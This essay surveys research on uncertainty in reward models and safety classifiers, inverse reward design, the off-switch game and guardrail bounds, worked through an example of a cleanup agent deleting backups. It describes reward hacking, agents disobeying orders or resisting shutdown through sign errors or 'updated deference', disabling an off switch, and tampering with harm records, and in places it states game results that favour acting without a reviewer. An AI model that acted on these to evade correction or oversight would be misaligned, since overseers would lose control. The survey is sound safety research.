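A Bayesian last layer obtains an uncertainty estimate from a single model. A language model first converts the prompt and output into a list of numbers *z*, called an embedding. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, r = θᵀz. Instead of settling on one set of weights θ, the method keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the weights that fit the training comparisons. The standard deviation of the score is then

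u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons. z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected outputs, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that controls how uncertain the model is before it has any data.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, λ is 1, and 99 training comparisons differ by one unit in the first number and not at all in the second. *H* then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An output with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. The method assigns more uncertainty to features that didn't vary in its training comparisons.

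To save computation, *RewardUQ* uses this version of the formula, which leaves out a weight that depends on how close each comparison was. Without that weight, swapping the preferred and rejected outputs doesn't change *H*. The uncertainty is therefore the same whether raters were unanimous or evenly split, so it measures unfamiliarity but not disagreement.

*RewardUQ* compared four methods. Two were a Bayesian last layer and an ensemble of small networks, both on top of a frozen language model. The third was an ensemble of adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust every layer. The fourth was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one model and measures how much its scores vary. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the preferred output.

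Their main measure counts a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges of the two scores don't overlap. It rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. In the measure's simplest form, a model that is confident in 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones scores 0.2.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that rely on a frozen language model improved considerably when that model had already been trained on 26 million preference comparisons. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the methods that adjust the model itself. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to the larger models' overconfidence.

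The two models that the researchers examined closely looked well calibrated. The expected calibration error of the predicted preferences was below 0.1, and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. The low error of the bounds is weaker evidence than it seems. That error increases only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted range, so a model that always gave a range of 0 to 1 would score perfectly.

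### How uncertainty should enter training

*RewardUQ* didn't test what happens when a policy is trained against these scores. Such a policy tends to find outputs that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. Developers limit this by penalizing the policy for moving away from its original behavior, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed to limit it further by combining an ensemble's scores in one of three ways:

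- *Mean.* This gives the deletion above a reward of 1. It offers little protection, because the policy can gain by exploiting a single member that overrates an output.
- *Worst case.* This takes the lowest score, −1. It works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output.
- *Uncertainty-weighted.* This subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the deletion gets 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25.

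Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula for the reward that training should use:

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here *E* is an average over the plausible rewards. The formula is derived by assuming an adversary who shifts probability toward low rewards but incurs a penalty, proportional to β, for departing from the model's own estimate. The formula gives the mean when β is very large, because the penalty stops the adversary from shifting anything, and the lowest plausible reward when β is close to zero. If the plausible rewards follow a bell curve, it gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

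For the five deletion scores, the exact formula and the bell-curve version give the following rewards.

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −11.5 |

In the last row, the bell-curve version falls far below −1, the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that this is too pessimistic but still recommend the bell-curve version as a default for small ensembles, which can't estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for five members.

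The theory's case for caution depends on expecting the policy to exploit errors. If one treats the reward as merely uncertain, with no adversary, the same approach gives the mean *plus* the variance divided by 2β, so uncertainty makes an action more attractive. The adversary's β needn't equal the β that restrains the policy. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and present no experiments on whether that works well.

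A cautious reward is also less useful to an agent that has to decide whether to ask. At β = 1, the exact formula gives the deletion 0.16, the same as an action that all five members score at 0.16. The policy should value the two equally in training, but before acting, the agent has more reason to check with someone about the deletion, because the members disagree about it. A judge that passes doubtful cases to an engineer should therefore keep the mean and the standard deviation separate.

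Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, show that a penalty for uncertainty can reduce the risk of a bad policy when the penalty's assumptions hold. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to a short answer about who created Superman. Their method restrains the policy more where the scores vary more. In a simulated choice among three actions, ordinary training had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than picking at random, compared with 0.15% for their method.

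The accompanying proof assumes that each score is the true reward plus random noise that averages zero. That assumption is false if every member overrates the same outputs. The variance for those outputs may be low, in which case the method would not stop the policy from producing them more often.

### Members that share a mistake

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found early evidence that an ensemble's members make the same mistakes. They fine-tuned copies of one small language model on people's comparisons of summaries. Each copy had a new final layer and a different random half of the data. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was a poor indicator of which predictions were wrong.

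To measure how well an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error, Gleave and Irving trained another model on the full dataset and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from those predictions and compared its disagreement with its error on each case. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the cases perfectly by error. They suspected that the ensemble's models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

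Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. The researchers fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining picked the best of 16 summaries or replies from a policy, they chose differently more than half the time.

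That diversity made ensembles more useful. For the largest models on the summarization task, the researchers used a single reward model or an ensemble to pick the best of several summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the picks with the original policy's summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

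Even in the more diverse ensembles, the members shared some errors. About 8% of the replies in one training set were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. In each case the members all gave these outputs higher scores, so a penalty for disagreement couldn't have prevented the changes.

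Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. During training, a policy can move into regions where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong way. The members can also share errors because they all learn from the same preference data. For example, if engineers slightly prefer deletion reports that list every file, each member may learn to reward lists. An agent could then get high scores from all of them by attaching a list to an unacceptable deletion.

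Later work has made uncertainty estimates less computationally demanding. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes an estimate designed to work with any trained reward model, without the memory and computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of a model and differ only in their final layers or adapters. It also describes a method that averages the members' parameters into one model. Averaging can improve reliability on unfamiliar inputs, but it removes the disagreement among members that served as the uncertainty estimate.

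These savings don't resolve the objection, and sharing more of the model may strengthen it. All four methods in *RewardUQ* also build on a single pretrained model. The starting model mattered more than the method, as one would expect if both the scores and their uncertainty depend on how that model represents its inputs. If its embedding of a routine deletion is nearly the same as its embedding of a deletion that a legal order prohibits, a Bayesian last layer will be almost equally sure about both.

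A company could instead combine models from different developers, trained on different reviewers' verdicts, which should make shared mistakes less common. But Scherrer and colleagues found strong agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on moral dilemmas, which suggests that models from different companies may still share some mistakes.

### How well safety classifiers are calibrated

Safety classifiers avoid the main problem with preference scores because each label applies to one prompt or reply. The output is therefore a probability that this item is unsafe by the standard used for labeling. Most are language models that produce the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability comes from comparing how likely each word is.

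*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of 13 classifiers on seven datasets held out from the training of the paper's own model. The table gives the ECE of the best-calibrated size of each model.

| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest replies | PHTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
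| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
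| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The differences between datasets are larger than the differences between averages. Llama Guard 3 has a calibration error of 0.02 on replies to XSTest and 0.27 on BeaverTails. Part of this gap may come from different standards for what counts as unsafe. BeaverTails counts a reply as unsafe if it falls under any of 14 categories of harm, so a classifier trained on a narrower policy will look miscalibrated there even if it perfectly predicts which replies violate its own policy.

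Average ECE can also hide very confident mistakes. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same average ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), is 1.69, compared with 0.50 for NemoGuard. Log loss penalizes a wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence far more than one given with 90%, so Llama Guard 4 evidently makes some errors with near certainty.

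Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard reverses the usual procedure by hiding parts of the text and measuring how well it can reconstruct them under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe". Applying the sigmoid function σ to the difference between the two log-likelihoods gives the probability that the text is unsafe. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error of the 13.

That calculation assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and LLaDA-Guard's training data was balanced that way. An agent's commands probably aren't split so evenly. If only 1% of them are unacceptable, and the acceptable and unacceptable commands otherwise resemble the safe and unsafe training examples, then a classifier score of 0.9 means the probability that a command is unacceptable is about 8%. A score of 0.5 means it is 1%. A company can correct for this if it knows how common unacceptable commands are.

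*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models, all older open ones, and four dedicated classifiers as moderators. It used about 200 items from each of seven datasets, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models had the following expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | BeaverTails | XSTest | Ethics | WildGuard | Aegis | ToxiChat | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
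| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

A model can have a low calibration error and still moderate poorly. With all items pooled, OLMo had one of the two lowest expected calibration errors (ECE), 0.127, yet it missed 54% of the harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign content. Its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, so its probabilities were well calibrated only for harmful content.

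All six models were overconfident. Hu adjusted their probabilities with *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labeled examples. For Gemma the constant was about 6.2, which turns a probability of 99% into 68%. Across the models, this cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted and tested each constant on halves of the same pool of items, so the result doesn't show whether the correction would hold on new kinds of content. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it can't help an engineer find the most doubtful ones.

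The dedicated classifiers had an average ECE of 0.13 on datasets with no documented overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Some of them missed more harm, though. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.155, compared with 0.10 in Lek and colleagues' test, and ShieldGemma 9B had 0.18, compared with 0.12. A company therefore can't assume that a published figure will apply to its agent's commands.

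Small changes to an input can also shift the probabilities. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe reply with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and instructed each classifier to judge only the reply. Qwen3Guard labeled the reply unsafe 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6. Granite Guardian's false alarm rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.8% when they contained one phrase typical of attacks to 10.6% when they contained three.

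The format of the question also affects error rates. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions in the Ethics dataset that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

### What a probability of 0.5 means

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a proposed deletion a 0.5 probability of being unacceptable. The deletion may be borderline, so that every careful reviewer finds it a close call. It may be unfamiliar, because the training data contained nothing like it. Or it may be disputed, with some reviewers confident that it is acceptable and others confident that it is not, as in the split votes discussed earlier. The company should respond differently to each of these cases.

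| Reason for 0.5 | What ensemble members would ideally output | What reviewers do | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | All near 0.5 | Each is torn | Choose a safer action, or clarify the rule |
| Unfamiliar | Some near 0, others near 1 | They agree once they see the case | Ask a reviewer and add the verdict to the training data |
| Disputed | All near 0.5 | Each is sure, but they disagree | Decide whose verdict counts |

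An ensemble can at best separate unfamiliar cases from borderline and disputed ones. A model trained on only one verdict per case can't distinguish borderline cases from disputed ones, because both kinds produce about equal numbers of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts. To tell them apart, the company needs several verdicts per case and a record of who gave each one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures disagreement among models and variation among annotators separately, but then uses both to discount the reward. In simulations with synthetic annotators, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Discounting is a reasonable response to either kind of uncertainty during training. An agent deciding what to do next would need the two measurements separately, because more training data could resolve disagreement among models but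 not variation among annotators.

Classifiers often don't score unfamiliar cases near 0.5. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to classifiers a little at a time, many classifiers jumped from a low probability of "unsafe" to near certainty as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared, even in harmless prompts. On the harmless prompts with two attack-like phrases, WildGuard raised only one false alarm, but it did so with 99.4% confidence. If the company sends its engineer only the commands that score near 0.5, she won't see mistakes like this. She should also review a random sample of the commands on which the classifier is confident.

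## Inferring what the principal wants

Developers train reward models and safety classifiers to produce a score, then estimate how far to trust that score. Alternatively, an agent can represent its uncertainty from the start by keeping a probability distribution over what its principal might want and updating it on whatever the principal writes, orders or forbids. This resembles spreading credence over moral theories, except that the agent can usually find out what the principal wants.

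### The stated objective as evidence

Developers often state what they want as a *reward function*, a formula that gives points to outcomes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should treat this formula as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behavior, by her own standards, in the environment she had in mind:

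P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value that the intended reward assigns to the behavior the stated reward produces in that environment. The constant β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose an engineer runs the company's cleanup agent on a test server with 100 gigabytes of temporary files, 10 gigabytes of files in use, and no backups. She considers two reward functions. The simpler one gives a point for every gigabyte freed, so the agent would delete everything. The one she chooses also subtracts five points for every gigabyte of in-use files deleted, so the agent deletes only the temporary files. Let β be 0.1, and let three possible intended rewards be equally likely at first.

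| What the company might want | Points per GB of temporary files deleted | Files in use | Backups | Chance she picks the reward she did | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she wrote | 1 | −5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.44 |
| The same, but keep the backups | 1 | −5 | −1 | 0.993 | 0.44 |
| As much free space as possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.12 |

If the company wanted as much space as possible, the simpler reward would have earned 110 points on the test server instead of 100, so the designer's choice counts against that possibility. But the server had no backups, so the test can't distinguish the first two rows, and the agent stays uncertain about the things its designer never had to consider.

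Now the agent finds 50 gigabytes of backups on the real server. Deleting them is worth 50 points under the first and third rewards and −50 under the second, which averages about +6, so an agent that maximizes its average reward will delete them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such an agent behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function, so its uncertainty makes no difference. They instead have the agent maximize its reward under the least favorable candidate reward function. Deletion then scores −50 and leaving the backups alone scores 0, so the agent leaves them.

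They tested this in a simulated grid world whose designer had planned for dirt and grass but forgotten about lava. The cautious agent mostly avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar terrain types, because this made it harder to infer which rewards the designer might have intended.

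This kind of caution also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. It also depends on a zero point, which is as arbitrary here as in preference scores. If the zero point is set at doing nothing, an agent that is unsure enough will stay where it is.

Inverse reward design also requires the agent to know what its designer tested. If it doesn't, it has to notice for itself that a situation is new. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a video-game agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran on to the wall. Its training fitted getting the coin and reaching the wall equally well, so it should have asked for help. But several standard methods of detecting unfamiliar situations, including an ensemble, did no better than asking at random.

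### The off-switch game

An agent that maximizes its average reward can still benefit from knowing that it is uncertain, provided it can learn something before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze the simplest case. An agent is considering an action with value U to a human. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. The expected values are

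Act = E[U]

Switch off = 0

Wait = E[U × P(she allows it | U)]

A human who never errs allows the action only when U is positive, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the expected value of either alternative, and it is greater if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the agent thinks that deleting the backups is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the reviewer makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The second column repeats the calculation for an agent that is more confident.

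| | 0.6 chance of +10 | 0.95 chance of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect reviewer | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a reviewer who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

The confident agent does better by acting than by waiting for the fallible reviewer. On average, it would lose 1.9 points from her blocking good deletions and gain only 0.8 from her stopping bad ones. With this reviewer, waiting is the best choice only when the probability of +10 is between 1/3 and 8/9. Above that range the agent should act without waiting for her, and below it the agent should switch itself off without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

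Assuming a fixed 20% error rate may be too pessimistic about people. The paper assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Under its formula, a reviewer who blocks a +10 deletion 20% of the time would allow a −20 deletion only about 6% of the time. Waiting for her is then worth about 7.5 to the confident agent, which is still less than the value of acting.

These results suggest making agents unsure about their objectives, because an agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever the human errs. But in the paper's simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess doubt did more damage when the agent had more actions to choose from. Designers should therefore aim for calibrated uncertainty, with enough doubt that the agent isn't hard to correct but not so much that it becomes ineffective.

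### When a question is worth its cost

Waiting was free in that game, but real questions take up someone's time. Let *c* be the cost of asking, L the loss from an unacceptable action, and *p* the probability that the action is unacceptable. Acting without asking has an expected loss of p × L. If asking always prevents the loss, the agent should ask when

p × L > c, or p > c/L

If asking a question carries a loss of 1 and wrongly deleting the backups carries a loss of 200, an agent should ask whenever the chance that the deletion is unacceptable is above 0.5%. An agent that is 99% sure the deletion is acceptable should still ask. If the worst outcome were restarting a test server at a bad time, with a loss of 2, the threshold would be 50%.

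A fallible reviewer raises the threshold. Suppose she misses a share *m* of unacceptable actions and wrongly blocks a share *e* of acceptable ones, each worth B. The agent should then ask when

p × (1 − m) × L > c + (1 − p) × e × B

With *m* and *e* both at 20% and B at 10, the threshold is about 1.9%, nearly four times as high.

When the stakes are high, the threshold for asking is so low that small probabilities have to be accurate. Suppose a judge estimates a 0.3% chance that a deletion of a certain class is unacceptable, when the true rate is 3%. The agent will never ask about these deletions, and will lose an average of 6 points on each to save the 1 point it would lose by asking.

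The rule assumes that one answer settles the matter. More generally, a question is worth as much as the answer can be expected to improve what the agent does next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in grid worlds and studied the off-switch game mathematically, but researchers have applied this *value of information* to language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR that works as follows:

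1. A language model lists several things the user might want and rates how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible actions and questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the answer a user with each intent would give, revises the ratings, and estimates the value of the best action then available.
4. It asks only if the expected value after the answer, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the value of acting now.

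REVOIR doesn't choose questions by expected information gain, as other methods often do, because an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the agent's decision. For example, asking which of two equally good log cleaners the user prefers could yield a full bit of information but make no difference to the server.

On ADAPT, which tests planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, where users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often found that answering first was as good as asking. That works for answers, but a correction can't undo some actions, such as deleting backups. Language models played the users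 in these tests, and real people may be less cooperative.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a paper on training assistants with value-of-information objectives, notes that a question with little value of its own may make a later one useful. For example, the agent may have to ask who owns the backups before it can ask the owner about them.

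Even a good estimate of what a user wants is not permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help without being told to, therefore separates such estimates from a ledger of what the user has authorized. Only a verified consent, change of scope or withdrawal can alter the ledger.

### When the true objective is missing

All of these methods assume that the agent's list of possible objectives includes something close to the true one. Suppose a legal order forbids deleting the temporary files on the real server. All three intended rewards in the first table still give a point for deleting them, so even the worst-case agent would delete them.

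*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the list is wrong. In its model, a human sometimes gives mistaken orders, and a robot infers her preferences from the orders and does whatever it estimates to be best. If the robot has a correct model of her preferences, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it gains only by disobeying mistaken orders.

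In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. If nothing in the model can explain an order, the robot treats the order as a mistake. An agent with no concept of legal orders might dismiss the engineer's refusals this way. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage, because they made the robot more obedient and it still outperformed a blindly obedient one. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

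Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether a model fitted to each order alone would lead to the same action. If the model often leads to a different action, a feature is probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying from then on. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

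*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors can defeat such safeguards. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action yields a reward of 1, and a risky one yields either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error makes the agent count the −50 as +54. An agent with this error takes the risky action even if the human orders it to shut down, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. It loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average reward by 2.5, more than the highest possible reward. The agent is uncertain about its objective, as the theory recommends, but not about the part that contains the error.

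The trial period wouldn't catch every such error. Suppose the agent's model treats archiving a file and deleting it as the same action, "free space". For a month, the engineer orders the agent to archive files, and the model predicts every order correctly. When the trial ends, the agent starts deleting files.

Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't depend on the agent's whole model being right, and proposes a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that overrides everything else. In Carey's example, an agent with a hard-coded response to shutdown instructions has an average payoff of 0.9. This approach fails if the agent can avoid receiving the instruction, so Carey adds that the agent must have no incentive to remove or evade the module.

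### An agent with nothing left to learn

Even with a correct model, an agent may eventually lose its reason to defer. In the off-switch game, the human is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute develops this into a general objection in *updated deference*.

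Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the agent starts with a 0.6 chance of +10 and a 0.4 chance of −20, and can disable the switch and investigate the backups with 90% accuracy. This is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, compared with 3.2 for waiting for the fallible reviewer. Investigating alone is better whenever the agent is more accurate than she is. Once the agent has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to her. An agent that expects to reach that point also has a reason to resist shutdown now. Milli and colleagues observed part of this in their simulations. As the robot learned the human's preferences, it became less obedient, until it followed only the orders that were best.

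This does no harm if the agent learns the right objective. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger of learning the wrong one with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI doesn't know the color, so it has a reason to keep people around until it has asked them.

If people's behavior reveals the objective, the agent can learn from it and then stop deferring to them. Designers can't solve this problem by making the agent believe that it can't learn from people, because it would then have no reason to defer to them.

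The same article relays an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch paper. Russell replied that the agent starts from a broad prior and narrows it gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. He said it could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had ruled out the truth. If the prior excluded the true objective but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. Russell also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action that people might want to stop, for example if it uses scarce resources, so the agent should ask about that too unless it is sure that observing is harmless.

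Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops gathering evidence once it expects that more wouldn't be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people can currently state to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an agent that people could safely leave in charge but still couldn't switch off. According to the article, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

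Russell's argument seems adequate for now for an agent like the one on the company's servers. The engineer may know about a customer's phone call or a lawyer's warning that isn't recorded on the server, so the agent has to ask her. But as agents get better at finding things out, she will know less that they don't, and the off-switch theorem offers no protection against an agent that has settled on the wrong objective. The company should therefore be able to stop its agent by means that don't depend on the agent's doubts, such as Carey's module or training. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the agent learns to defer because of how the game rewards it, without being uncertain about human values.

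### A bound on the probability of harm

An agent may also be unsure how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for an upper limit on the chance of harm when several theories fit the data. "Harm" can be any yes-or-no event, so it could mean that the engineer would judge an action unacceptable.

Suppose four theories about the backups are still possible.

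| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that deletion is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy exists | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| A second copy exists but is slightly out of date | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| No second copy exists | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| A legal order covers the backups | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The weighted average is about 4.5%. But only one theory is true, and if it is the last one, the true chance of harm is 20 times the average. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory as an upper limit. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. With α at 0.1, only the first two theories qualify and the limit is 1%. With α at 0.05, the third also qualifies and the limit is 30%. With α at 0.01, all four qualify and the limit is 90%.

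They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this limit at any step, provided that

α < δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the probability that the agent gave the true theory before it saw any data. If that was one in a thousand and the company wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. The agent then has to take nearly every surviving theory seriously, including some very unlikely ones.

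The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero, that the agent can calculate the probabilities exactly, and that its data contains information about harm. Milli et al. and Carey question the first assumption. For data made up of independent samples, a simpler version needs only one theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. This version holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much. An agent's data also isn't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

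This matters when an agent influences the verdicts on its own behavior. Under one theory, an outcome counts as harm when harm occurs. Under another, it counts when someone records harm. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data collected under those conditions will favor the right one. If α is small enough, both stay on the list of plausible theories. The guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the first theory treats tampering as harmful.

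Bengio and colleagues used simulated slot machines to test the limit. Each of ten machines had up to ten features, and its average payout depended on which features were valuable. There were 1,024 possible theories about which ones were, all equally likely at first. A machine exploded if its payout was too high, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 plays, and a guardrail blocked any play whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold.

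When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every play, so there were few explosions but also little reward, while an α close to 1 blocked few plays and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the weighted average. The theorem also requires an α below 0.00005 for 95% confidence here, so its guarantee applies only when the guardrail blocks almost every play. With a large α, the estimates were usually too high, but they were too low for the most dangerous plays, which had a 50% chance of an explosion.

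Even a guardrail given the true theory often failed when the threshold was 10%, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 plays has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Risk also accumulates under the rule for asking. If an agent runs 1,000 commands without asking, and each has just under a 0.5% chance of being unacceptable, the threshold for asking, it will take about five unacceptable actions.

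The 2024 paper listed six open problems, including how to avoid excessive caution, how to estimate the probabilities efficiently, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of them. It proposes training a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, contested claims enter the training data only as records of who said what. For example, the data would record as fact that an engineer said the backups are redundant, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether they are.

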